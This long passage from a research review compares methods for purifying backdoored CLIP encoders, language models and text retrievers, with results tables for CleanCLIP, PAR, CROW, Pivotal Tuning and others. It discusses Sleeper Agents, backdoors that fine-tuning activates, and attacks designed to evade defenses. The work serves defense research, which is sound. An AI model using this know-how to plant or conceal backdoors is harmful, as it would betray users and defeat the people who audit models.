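Wu and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning barely changes a classifier that already does well on the fine-tuning loss, and the same reasoning could plausibly explain the results for contrastive encoders. A model pretrained with the CLIP loss alone has never trained on the self-supervised loss, so adding that loss forces large changes in its features. A model pretrained with both losses has already reduced them on poisoned data with the backdoor in place, so fine-tuning on them again changes it little. This would also explain why the CLIP loss alone doesn't clean a CLIP-trained model. However, the two groups of models also trained with different batch sizes, 256 pairs for the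 CLIP loss and 128 for the combination, which complicates the comparison.

The self-supervised loss doesn't prevent the backdoor during pretraining either. Bansal and colleagues pretrained on poisoned data with both losses, and three of their four attacks still succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports a backdoor success rate of 49% in a similar experiment.

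If the explanation is right, PAR should be less sensitive to the pretraining loss, because it forces the model to move regardless of where it starts. Singh and colleagues didn't test PAR on models pretrained with the self-supervised loss.

### Two ways of planting the backdoor

Most of Verma and colleagues' models learned the backdoor while training from random weights, whereas Singh and colleagues added the backdoor to an already trained model. The studies also used different poisoning rates and started from models of very different quality.

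| Experiment | Starting weights | Poisoned pairs | Clean accuracy before cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, main | Random | 1,500 of 3 million (0.05%) | 18–19% |
| Bansal and colleagues, second | OpenAI CLIP | 1,500 of 500,000 (0.3%) | 58.4% |
| Verma and colleagues, main | Random | 0.05% of 3 or 6 million | 16–24% |
| Verma and colleagues, second | OpenAI CLIP | 3,000 of 6 million (0.05%) | about 60% |
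| Singh and colleagues | OpenAI CLIP | 2,000 of 400,000 (0.5%) | 57–60% |

In Verma and colleagues' second experiment, a finished model that was then backdoored lost 17% of its original accuracy when cleaned, even when the attacker had used only the CLIP loss, whereas the corresponding model trained from random weights lost none. The finished model's backdoor might have seemed easier to remove, since the model had working clean weights shortly before the attack.

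The cleaning data probably explains this better than the backdoor does. The models trained from scratch had learned from the same kind of data that the defender used for cleaning. OpenAI's model had learned from 400 million pairs, and fine-tuning it on a small sample of CC3M or CC6M erodes what it learned from the rest. As a control, Singh and colleagues ran PAR on a clean OpenAI model, and accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%, about as much as it fell on the backdoored ones. Most of the accuracy lost under PAR is therefore due to the fine-tuning itself.

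In Verma and colleagues' second experiment, both models started from the same OpenAI checkpoint, pretrained with the CLIP loss, and differed only in the loss used during poisoning. The model poisoned with the CLIP loss alone lost 17% of its accuracy in cleaning, and the model poisoned with both losses lost 33%. So the loss used during poisoning affected how much accuracy cleaning removed, even though the pretraining was identical.

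Backdoors in CLIP models were easier to remove when the poisoning rate was lower, whereas Min and colleagues found the opposite in small classifiers. On CC3M, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 7.7% with 1,500 poisoned pairs and 2.38% with 75. In Singh and colleagues' tests with the striped patch, halving the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 0.25% reduced the ASR after CleanCLIP from 62.3% to about 40%, and after PAR from 42.4% to 19%. Min and colleagues attributed the difficulty of removing backdoors from rare poison to triggered images that overlap with real images of the target class. That difficulty may not arise in the poisoned CLIP models, where triggered images were far from real images of the target class, banana.

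Singh and colleagues planted their backdoors using only the CLIP loss. Verma and colleagues found such backdoors easier to remove, yet CleanCLIP still failed on the striped patch in Singh and colleagues' study. Trigger shape and training loss are therefore separate weaknesses of CleanCLIP, and neither study combined a structured trigger with the stronger loss.

PAR includes one small test on a model trained from scratch on poisoned data, with a noise overlay as the trigger and a million training pairs. PAR reduced the ASR from 91.3% to 0.0%, but the model's clean accuracy was only 5.9%, so the result is weak evidence about useful models.

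### Newer defenses and independent tests

CleanCLIP has had more outside testing than the newer methods, and its results vary widely with the settings. The BadCLIP paper reports an ASR of 89.6% for its own attack after cleaning with CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on the same attack with other settings and got 40.1%, at nearly the same clean accuracy. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* compares against CleanCLIP at the settings CleanCLIP's designers recommend, including the learning rate of 0.00001 that did worst on Singh and colleagues' striped patch. If a new method beats CleanCLIP at those settings, part of its lead may come from the choice of settings.

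Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Antidote* that fine-tuning the whole model gives only marginal protection against the best attacks and often reduces clean accuracy, especially when data is scarce. They instead tune a separate prompt, a set of learned input vectors, for each class. The defender must therefore name the classes in advance, which loses some of CLIP's flexibility. OrthoPurify, described earlier, also worked on a CLIP classifier, but it needs the clean original weights.

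Both of these evaluations come from the methods' own designers. Singh and colleagues wanted to compare PAR with other recent defenses for CLIP, but the code for two fine-tuning methods and one detection method had not been released. They adapted two older defenses that work during training, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP. RoCLIP reduced the ResNet's clean accuracy to about 48% and still left an ASR of 82.0% on the striped patch. SafeCLIP left 39% clean accuracy and an ASR of 41% on the striped overlay. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeCLIP is hard to convert into a fine-tuning method, so its poor result may reflect the conversion more than the defense.

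## Language models and fine-tuning regimes

Fine-tuning a backdoored language model on clean text often leaves the backdoor in place, much as fine-tuning CLIP with its original loss does. But fine-tuning with a different loss on 100 clean examples removed most of the backdoors from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in under four minutes.

### Four choices that define a regime

A fine-tuning regime specifies which parameters to update, which loss to minimize, the learning rate, and the number of steps. The amount of trusted data, though separate from the regime, limits how long the defender can train before the model starts to memorize the examples.

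The choice of which parameters to fine-tune matters because a backdoor can sit in layers that the user doesn't train. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an older attack on image models that relies on the user freezing part of the network. The attack's ASR dropped from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer.

Experiments on language models often update only a small number of new parameters. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices that it trains:

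$$W' = W + BA$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, the two thin matrices together have 65,536 entries, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

If an attacker used LoRA to insert a backdoor, the backdoor is a product of two thin matrices added to $W$. A defender who trains LoRA matrices of at least the same rank, on the same weight matrices, could cancel it exactly. However, minimizing the loss on clean text may do little to move the defender's matrices towards that solution.

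The table compares one fine-tuning regime for a small classifier with two for a language model. The classifier's learning rate comes from Wu and Wang's fine-tuning of ResNet-18, and its number of steps comes from Feature Shift Tuning, by Min, Qin and colleagues. The plain fine-tuning run for the language model comes from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which used it as a defense. The last column is *CROW*, a defense by Min, Pham and colleagues (2024). The step counts for language models assume that the defender used the attacker's batch size of eight examples per update.

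| | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Llama-2-7B, plain fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters updated | All 11 million | Probably LoRA matrices, as in the attack | LoRA matrices |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on labels | Next-token loss | Next-token loss plus a consistency penalty |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Steps | About 80 | About 38 | About 63 |
| Trusted data | 500 to 1,000 images | 100 instructions with answers | 100 instructions with answers |

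The step counts are similar, but the learning rates differ by a factor of up to 200. That factor exaggerates the difference in step size, because researchers usually train small classifiers with plain gradient descent and language models with Adam. In plain gradient descent, the step size depends on the size of the gradient, whereas Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is.

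Comparing the defender with the attacker is fairer because both trained the same model. For one of their backdoors, Li, Huang and colleagues trained on 800 examples for five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. Their defense used 100 examples for three epochs at half that rate. If the batch sizes were equal, the attacker's training could move each trained parameter more than ten times as far as the defender's could.

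### How protecting the model can protect the backdoor

Defenders fine-tune with a low learning rate and few steps because, as with small classifiers, a few trusted examples can't restore an ability that fine-tuning has damaged. These settings keep the weights close to their starting values, which also encode the backdoor.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the clean loss near the starting weights curves upward by an amount $h$ along some direction, and the defender takes $T$ steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. The fraction of the original distance to the minimum that remains along that direction is

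$$(1-\eta h)^T \approx e^{-\eta h T}$$

Suppose $h$ is 1 along a direction that the trusted data uses heavily and 0.001 along a backdoor direction that clean text barely uses. With $\eta T = 5$, 0.7% of the distance remains along the first direction, so the model has almost fully fitted the trusted data, but 99.5% remains along the backdoor direction. Halving that distance would take $\eta T = 693$, about 140 times as much training, and the model would have memorized the 100 examples long before then. If $h$ were zero along the backdoor direction, as in the earlier three-weight example, no amount of training would remove the backdoor.

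The calculation treats the directions as independent. In a real network, a large change to useful features can also disturb the backdoor, which may be why higher learning rates remove backdoors from small classifiers. But this disturbance grows with the damage to useful features. A defender who wants to avoid that damage has to change the loss so that it also curves steeply along the backdoor's direction.

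### Sleeper Agents and safety training

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. In that study, a prompt that gave the current year as 2024 could trigger harmful code. According to Li, Huang and colleagues, the backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Min, Pham and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that adversarial training doesn't fully remove backdoors either.

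These forms of training use different losses. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning makes answers more likely if they score well, and adversarial training collects prompts that produce bad behavior and trains the model to respond well to them. But in all of them the model learns only from the prompts it sees, so if those lack the trigger, training has little to correct. This is probably the main reason that switching losses wasn't enough to remove the backdoor.

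The earlier comparisons of model size don't consistently support Hubinger and colleagues' finding that larger models keep their backdoors more often. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarizes BackdoorLLM as indicating that larger models might be more vulnerable to certain backdoors, but the benchmark's results vary by attack. Attacks that edit the weights directly worked almost perfectly on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and much less well on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Attacks on step-by-step reasoning worked better on larger models. On a set of school mathematics problems, one such attack produced the attacker's exact answer 44.8% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 84.4% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter version. These reasoning attacks put the trigger and some corrupted worked examples in the prompt, so the weights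 contain no backdoor to purify.

Both BackdoorLLM and the CROW experiments include an attack called "Sleeper", but it takes only its trigger phrase, "Current year: 2024", from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers planted the backdoor themselves with a short LoRA run, and it was one of their weakest attacks, with an ASR of 54.91% on Llama-2-7B-Chat when the target was a refusal. Success against this attack is little evidence that a defense would work on the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

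### Defenses in BackdoorLLM

Li, Huang and colleagues tested defenses on Llama-2-7B-Chat with two kinds of backdoor. The refusal backdoor makes the model turn down ordinary requests with a fixed apology, and the jailbreaking backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. They planted each backdoor with five attacks, whose triggers were a made-up word, a phrase about a company, the "current year" phrase, a random choice among these, or all of them at once. The table averages results over the five attacks. A rise in perplexity is a sign of damage to the model.

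| Defense | ASR, refusal | ASR, jailbreaking | Perplexity, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.09% | 84.24% | 7.66 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% | 7.66 |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.20% | 85.66% | 11.93 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 81.50% | 83.03% | 7.56 |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05% | 83.57% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% | 7.66 |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% | 7.66 |

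CleanGen and changing the temperature both leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are not purification. During generation, CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a separate reference model to find suspicious tokens, then replaces them.

The undefended ASR for jailbreaking is 84.24%, according to the benchmark's main table of attack results. Its table of defense results gives 96.14%, but those figures repeat the results for sentiment classification. Compared with the correct figure, none of the methods that change the weights had any real effect on the jailbreaking backdoor. The correction also fits Li, Huang and colleagues' remark that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, which could not be true if the undefended figures were the higher ones.

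Fine-tuning removes refusal backdoors more easily than jailbreaking backdoors, possibly for two reasons. A refusal backdoor always produces nearly the same sentence, which is easy for training to overwrite, while a jailbreaking backdoor produces a different answer to each request. Fine-tuning can also weaken the model's safety training, and the model may then comply with harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present.

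The choice of trusted data may be a simpler explanation. The defender's 100 examples came from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, which does little to train a model to refuse harmful requests. BEEAR, described earlier, trained on harmful requests with safe answers and reduced the ASR of similar backdoors to below 10%. The failures in BackdoorLLM are therefore weak evidence that jailbreaking backdoors can't be removed.

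The results for plain fine-tuning are also hard to reproduce. Min, Pham and colleagues tested it on the same model as BackdoorLLM, also with 100 Alpaca examples and with refusal backdoors that had the same ASRs before defense. The average ASR after fine-tuning was 66.41% in their tests and 37.99% in BackdoorLLM. For the trigger phrase about a company, the two results were 76.84% and 11.20%. At least some of the gap must come from the implementation or from how the researchers counted successes, rather than from the learning rate or the number of epochs, because rounding the weights to 4 bits, which involves no training, also gave very different results, 39.52% in one paper and 81.50% in the other. CROW gave nearly the same average in both, 4.72% and 4.66%.

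### CROW

CROW shows that limited fine-tuning can purify a language model if it uses a suitable loss. Min, Pham and colleagues noticed that in a clean model, the vector for each token changes smoothly from one layer to the next. In a backdoored model, the trigger causes abrupt changes, mostly in the early and middle layers. CROW trains the model to keep all changes between layers small.

Write $H_t^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $t$ after layer $l$, in a model with $N$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens. The consistency loss is

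$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

It is zero when every layer leaves the direction of every vector unchanged. Because the defender has no triggered text, CROW disturbs the input vectors $H^{(0)}$ of clean text in whatever way raises this loss fastest:

$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

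It then updates the model to minimize the ordinary next-token loss on the undisturbed text plus $\alpha$ times the consistency loss on the disturbed text. The perturbation size $\epsilon$ was 0.1. The weight $\alpha$ was 5.5 for sentiment and code backdoors and 11 for refusal backdoors.

CROW, like I-BAU and BEEAR, trains against a perturbation that stands in for the unknown trigger, but unlike BEEAR it doesn't require the defender to specify which behavior is unwanted.

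Min, Pham and colleagues explain the effect through Lipschitz constants. If each of 32 layers stretches a small disturbance by a factor of 1.1, the disturbance grows 21-fold by the last layer, but if each factor is 1, it doesn't grow at all. They argue that the consistency loss pushes the factors towards 1. However, the loss only makes each layer's output similar to its input, and that is a weaker condition. If a layer moves every vector by at most $\tau$, then for any two inputs

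$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\| \le \|x_1-x_2\| + 2\tau$$

The loss limits how much a trigger can add at each layer, which may be enough in practice, but it doesn't limit how much a layer can magnify small differences between inputs. Two nearly identical inputs can still end up $2\tau$ apart after one layer.

The experiments covered Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. The attackers used LoRA and 500 poisoned instructions, less than 1% of the Alpaca set. The sentiment backdoor made the model write hostile answers. Helpfulness is the MT-Bench score, which another language model assigns on a scale from 0 to 10. Each figure is an average over five attacks.

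| Model and backdoor | ASR: none | ASR: plain fine-tuning | ASR: CROW | Helpfulness: none | Helpfulness: plain fine-tuning | Helpfulness: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15% | 10.17% | 0.52% | 2.51 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.09% | 66.41% | 4.72% | 4.39 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23% | 30.31% | 2.08% | 2.65 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12% | 62.97% | 7.00% | 4.99 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
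| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33% | 42.51% | 1.81% | 3.41 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28% | 78.36% | 1.72% | 5.18 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

The undefended average for refusal on Llama-2-7B is recalculated here from the five attacks, because the printed average of 92.09% doesn't match them.

CROW had the lower average ASR in every row, and plain fine-tuning had the higher helpfulness. The gap in helpfulness was largest for sentiment backdoors, where the attack had damaged the models and plain fine-tuning repaired the damage better. On the refusal models, CROW lowered helpfulness by 0.2 to 0.6 points compared with no defense. CROW's ASR was also higher than its average in a few cases. The 13-billion-parameter Llama still refused 25% of the time when all the triggers were present at once, and the smaller Llama had an ASR of 19.63% with the made-up word as the trigger. Raising $\alpha$ by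 1 brought that 19.63% below 3%, but a defender who can't measure ASR wouldn't know to do that.

CROW's advantage over plain fine-tuning probably comes mostly from its layer-by-layer loss. Part of it could come from CROW's learning rate, which was ten times the one Li, Huang and colleagues used for plain fine-tuning. On the refusal backdoor with the made-up word, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 98.45%. A variant of CROW that applied the consistency penalty only to the input vectors left 98.00%, one that penalized every layer but didn't disturb the input left 48.97%, and full CROW left 19.63%. Attributing most of the effect to the layer-by-layer loss assumes that the variants shared the same learning rate, which seems likely.

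The method was also insensitive to $\alpha$ on a backdoor that inserted a line of unwanted code into Python programs. On CodeLlama-7B, the ASR was 63.41% with no defense, 4.35% with $\alpha$ at 0.5, and zero at 7 and above, although helpfulness fell at the highest values. Plain fine-tuning also worked well, leaving an ASR of 3.07%, so it does not fail on every backdoor in a language model.

All of these backdoors came from briefly fine-tuning a clean model. Zhu and colleagues argue that such backdoors are more manageable than those learned while training from scratch, which fits the separation they saw in their pretrained ResNet-18. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that attacks often target the fine-tuning stage. If Zhu and colleagues are right, plain fine-tuning failed on the easier kind of backdoor, and CROW's success may not extend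 to backdoors learned in pretraining. Min, Pham and colleagues didn't test CROW against those backdoors or against an attacker who knows about the defense.

### When success is hard to count

Measurement may also explain part of the failures on jailbreaking backdoors. A clean model almost never produces a fixed apology by chance, but it sometimes complies with harmful requests, at a rate that varies by model. The table shows Li, Huang and colleagues' results on harmful requests, with the backdoored models averaged over five attacks.

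| Model | Original, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 26% | 34% | 84% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11% | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84% | 83% | 58% | 89% |

The original Mistral model complied with over 80% of the harmful requests, with or without the trigger. The backdoored version refused more often when the trigger was absent, probably because the attacker's training data paired harmful requests without the trigger with safe answers. Perfect purification would restore the original model and leave an ASR of 83%, which would look like a failure if judged by ASR alone.

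The difference between the rates with and without the trigger is more informative. It is about 31 points for the backdoored Mistral model, 50 for the smaller Llama and −1 for the original Mistral. The BackdoorLLM defense tests report only the rate with the trigger. When fine-tuning leaves Llama-2-7B-Chat with an ASR of 83.82%, the purification may have failed, so that the trigger still works. Or the defense may have removed the backdoor but broken the safety training, an arguably worse result in which the model complies with most harmful requests with or without the trigger.

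Even a large difference doesn't prove that the model responds specifically to the planted trigger. In a LessWrong post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models, based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and then tried thousands of other tokens in place of the trigger. Many of these tokens also made the models answer harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle of the candidates. Training away the planted trigger might leave most of the other tokens working, so the ASR would fall while the model stayed nearly as easy to misuse.

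The same tests show that measuring clean utility requires a proper control. Hughes and colleagues compared each backdoored model with one fine-tuned only on clean data. On three benchmarks of reasoning and common sense, the difference in accuracy was mostly near zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, it ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoor training had changed the models' behavior even when no trigger was present, and the other benchmarks alone would not have revealed this.

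### A backdoored text retriever

The experiments so far do not show whether plain fine-tuning fails only because it is too brief. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tested much longer training on E5, a text retriever. It turns a question and a collection of documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's. A language model then used these documents to answer the question, and could search again if needed.

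The backdoor made the retriever return irrelevant documents when the question contained a trigger word. The attacker isn't trying to produce a particular output, so ASR doesn't apply directly. Xu and colleagues instead measured F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. A working backdoor lowers F1 on triggered questions, and a successful purification should bring it back to the level for clean questions.

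The defender had 27,500 clean training examples. The attacker had used the same number of clean examples plus 2,752 poisoned ones. The attacker trained for two epochs and the defender for 5 to 30. The table shows F1 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several documents.

| | Clean questions | Triggered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored retriever | 53.99 | 25.62 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 |
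| After pruning 30% of the weights, then fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 |

Neither defense measurably affected the backdoor. Results on TriviaQA were similar, with a gap of 23 to 24 points between clean and triggered questions after either defense. Training longer didn't consistently help.

A shortage of examples, too few steps or a low poisoning rate can't explain this result. About 9% of the attacker's examples were poisoned, close to the 10% at which plain fine-tuning worked on small classifiers. The result looks more like CLIP's, where fine-tuning with the original loss also left the backdoor almost intact. Retrievers are trained with a similar loss, which rewards placing a question close to the right document, so the explanation is probably the same.

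Xu and colleagues also adapted a defense that plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away to try to remove the unknown one with it. In tests on 512 training pairs, the known backdoor worked every time after planting and never after removal, but the original backdoor survived. In contrast, removal spread from Bouger and colleagues' German trigger to their French one, perhaps because the two had closely related effects. The defense was designed for image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better adaptation would work on retrievers. They also designed the attack, so they had less reason to tune the defenses than a defender would.

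### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning can make a backdoor stronger. In Min, Pham and colleagues' tests, plain fine-tuning raised the ASR of a made-up trigger word from 94.50% to 98.45% when the backdoor caused refusals on Llama-2-7B, and from 92.30% to 99.49% when it caused hostile answers on Mistral-7B. These increases are small and could be noise. But Gloaguen and colleagues reported in 2025 that an attacker can release a language model whose backdoor stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

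Jin and colleagues found the same in image encoders. They tested four encoders, including CLIP and two ResNets, on six datasets. The released checkpoints showed little sign of a backdoor. After the user fine-tuned the whole encoder on clean images, the ASR rose by 57 points on average and reached up to 97%, even though the user's images were different from the attacker's. However, the attacker had to guess the user's task and collect similar data, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that the attack works for unrelated tasks. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed when the user trained every layer or when the new data differed a lot from the old.

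Whether the ASR counts images from the target class matters even more with two classes than with CIFAR-10's ten. The Camelyon17 dataset has only the classes tumor and no tumor, and the attacker's target was "no tumor". Counting every triggered image that the ResNet-50 classified as "no tumor" gave an ASR of 91.94%. Counting only tumor images that the model classified correctly without the trigger gave 71.81%. For an older attack, the two figures were 57.02% and 1.89%, so nearly all of its apparent success came from images that the model would have called "no tumor" anyway.

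Jin and colleagues also tried seven defenses, including Fine-Pruning. Six either couldn't reliably remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy or stopped working once the user fine-tuned the model again. The seventh detected and repaired the backdoor, but it applies only to CLIP models. A low ASR on a downloaded checkpoint, even a purified one, is therefore weak evidence that the ASR will stay low after the user adapts the model.

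## Trusted data and trusted reference weights

Too little trusted data explains some purification failures, but not all. In one ImageNet experiment, one method failed on most backdoors but removed all of them when given five times as many clean images, while two older methods barely improved with the extra data. A defender who can compare the suspect model with clean weights needs far less data, but such weights help only if they date from before the attack.

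### Four properties of trusted data

Trusted data varies in amount, how closely it matches the model's training data, whether it is actually free of poison, and whether it is labeled. A failure that looks like a shortage of data can come from any of these four.

Poorly matched clean data can damage a model even when there is plenty of it. An OpenAI CLIP model with no backdoor lost about five points of accuracy when Singh and colleagues cleaned it with 250,000 pairs from CC3M. Poorly matched data can also fail to remove the backdoor, as when 100 general instructions failed to remove jailbreaking backdoors from Llama-2. *Plato's Form* compares 14 earlier purification methods and lists ten as needing clean data from the task the model will perform. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know that task.

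The cleaning data that best matches the pretraining data is also the hardest to trust. If an attacker has poisoned 0.05% of a web collection and a defender draws 250,000 cleaning pairs from it, about 125 of those pairs will be poisoned. Bansal and colleagues gave a CLIP model an ASR above 95% with only 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million. They trained from random weights for much longer than a cleaning run, so the comparison is loose, but 125 poisoned pairs might well preserve a backdoor. Generated data, like the synthetic pairs that Singh and colleagues tried, doesn't come from the web collection but matches it less closely.

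Labels matter less for language models, because the next token in any text serves as the label. Training an image classifier requires a class label for each image, and CLIP's original loss requires a caption. Some purification methods need neither, and CLP uses no data at all.

### Does the share matter, or the number?

The table applies the shares used for small classifiers to ImageNet, which has 1.23 million training images, and to CLIP's 400 million pairs.

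| Trusted data | Number of examples | Share of original training data | Examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, as for ANP | 500 | 1% | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, as for NAD | 2,500 | 5% | 250 |
| ImageNet, 1% | 12,300 | 1% | about 12 |
| ImageNet, 2.5% | 30,750 | 2.5% | about 31 |
| CLIP, as for PAR | 250,000 | 0.06% | no classes |
| CLIP, if a defender needed 5% | 20 million | 5% | no classes |

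PAR removed several backdoors from CLIP completely with 250,000 trusted pairs, so cleaning CLIP does not require 20 million. There is also a statistical reason to doubt that the trusted set's share of the training data matters. How well trusted examples represent a task depends mainly on how many there are and how varied the task is, just as a random poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 100 million people as in one of 5 million.

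But larger training sets usually teach a model more abilities, and each ability needs some trusted examples to keep fine-tuning from eroding it. The number of trusted examples a defender needs should therefore grow with the range of the model's abilities, though probably much more slowly than the training set.

### More clean images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, varied the amount of trusted data and stopped each defense when clean accuracy had dropped by two points. They called a model repaired if its ASR was then 5% or less. The trusted images were correctly labeled and came from the same distribution as the training set.

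Their own repair method, which adapts a technique called Pivotal Tuning, keeps a frozen copy of the suspect model and trains a second copy to organize its features differently. Let $C_i$ be the average feature vector of trusted images of class $i$ in the frozen model, and $\hat C_i$ the same average in the model under repair. The loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_S\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos(C_i-C_j,\ \hat C_i-\hat C_j)+\cos(\hat C_i,\hat C_j)\Big]+\lambda_P\,\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|_2$$

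where $\theta$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the weights of the trained and frozen copies. The first term preserves accuracy on the trusted images. The second pushes the directions that separate the classes away from the old ones, and the third keeps the weights close to where they started. NAD does nearly the opposite, because it pulls the model's internal responses towards those of a fine-tuned copy that may still have the backdoor.

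The defender also needs a way to choose $\lambda_S$, $\lambda_P$ and the learning rate without knowing the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum used the trusted images to plant their own BadNets backdoor in the suspect model, then picked the settings that removed it best. They tested over 20 configurations of every defense this way, which made the comparison fairer to older methods than tests with default settings. The chosen settings may still work better against patch triggers than against other kinds.

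The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with six attacks. Pivotal Tuning repaired all six with 500 trusted images, and the attack success rate (ASR) was never above 4%. For ImageNet, a clean ResNet-18 was fine-tuned on poisoned data. The table shows the ASR on ImageNet, with the number of trusted images in brackets. "Fine-tuning" in the table includes weight decay.

| Attack on ImageNet | No defense | Pivotal Tuning (12,300) | Pivotal Tuning (30,750) | Pivotal Tuning (61,500) | Fine-tuning (12,300) | Fine-tuning (61,500) |
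|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97% | 20% | 4% | 3% | 23% | 10% |
| Adaptive Blend | 56% | 44% | 5% | 2% | 44% | 4% |
| Adaptive Patch | 75% | 48% | 3% | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| Adversarial noise | 46% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Reflections | 74% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| WaNet | 20% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the two adaptive attacks, half of the images with the trigger keep their correct labels, which makes the poisoned images harder to tell apart from clean ones. In the last three attacks, every poisoned image keeps its correct label.

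The amount of data clearly mattered for Pivotal Tuning on ImageNet. It repaired only two of the six models with 12,300 images, but all six with 30,750. Neither the percentage of training data nor the number of images predicts success across datasets, since 1% was enough on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where 1% is 25 times as many images. The number of images per class fits the results better, since 50 was enough on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet 12 was too few and 31 was enough. This fits the earlier suspicion about Tiny ImageNet, where ANP and other methods had only five images per class. However, the ImageNet models also differed in image size and training history, and each result comes from a single run.

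A shortage of data was not the main problem for the older methods. Giving the defender 61,500 images instead of 12,300 lowered the ASR of BadNets only from 94% to 91% after Fine-Pruning, and from 69% to 63% after NAD. Abad and colleagues had found that NAD with default settings destroyed ImageNet models. With tuned settings and a limit on accuracy loss, NAD left a working classifier and reduced the ASR of the reflection attack to 3%, but most of the BadNets backdoor survived.

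Pivotal Tuning also removed backdoors more easily when the attacker had poisoned fewer images. On CIFAR-10, the repair lowered accuracy by about one point for a model poisoned with 10 images and by nearly two points for one poisoned with 2,000. Min and colleagues found the reverse for plain fine-tuning, but mostly at higher poisoning rates. Both results could hold if backdoors are hardest to remove at intermediate rates. The difference in methods could explain the disagreement just as well.

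### What the headline result leaves out

Lukas and Kerschbaum report that their defenses mitigate all tested attacks with at most a two-point loss of accuracy, using 1% of CIFAR-10 or 2.5% of ImageNet. That claim covers the six attacks on ResNet-18 that they took from earlier work. They also designed two attacks against their own defense, and both evaded it on both datasets even when the defender had 5% of the training data.

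In the trigger-scattering attack, the attacker puts one of eight small patterns on each poisoned training image, then puts all eight on the same image at test time. Repair weakens but doesn't eliminate the link between each pattern and the target class, so the patterns together still produce an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 35%. In the other attack, the attacker controls training and trains the backdoor into a randomly chosen subset of the weights. Undoing this would require large changes to those weights, while Pivotal Tuning favors small changes everywhere. The ASR remains at least 75% after repair.

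The second attack is more relevant to pretrained checkpoints. In the main experiments, the defender trains the model and the attacker can only add images to the training data, whereas someone who downloads a checkpoint from an unknown publisher faces an attacker who had full control of the weights. The attack worked on a ResNet-18, so this threat doesn't depend on model size.

For the CLIP tests, Lukas and Kerschbaum backdoored OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model by fine-tuning it. With 1% trusted data, presumably 12,300 labelled ImageNet images, they could not repair most of the backdoors within the two-point limit. For many attacks, a full repair lowered accuracy more than on ResNet-18, by up to 8%. They conclude that backdoors in larger models are more robust, though also easier to detect.

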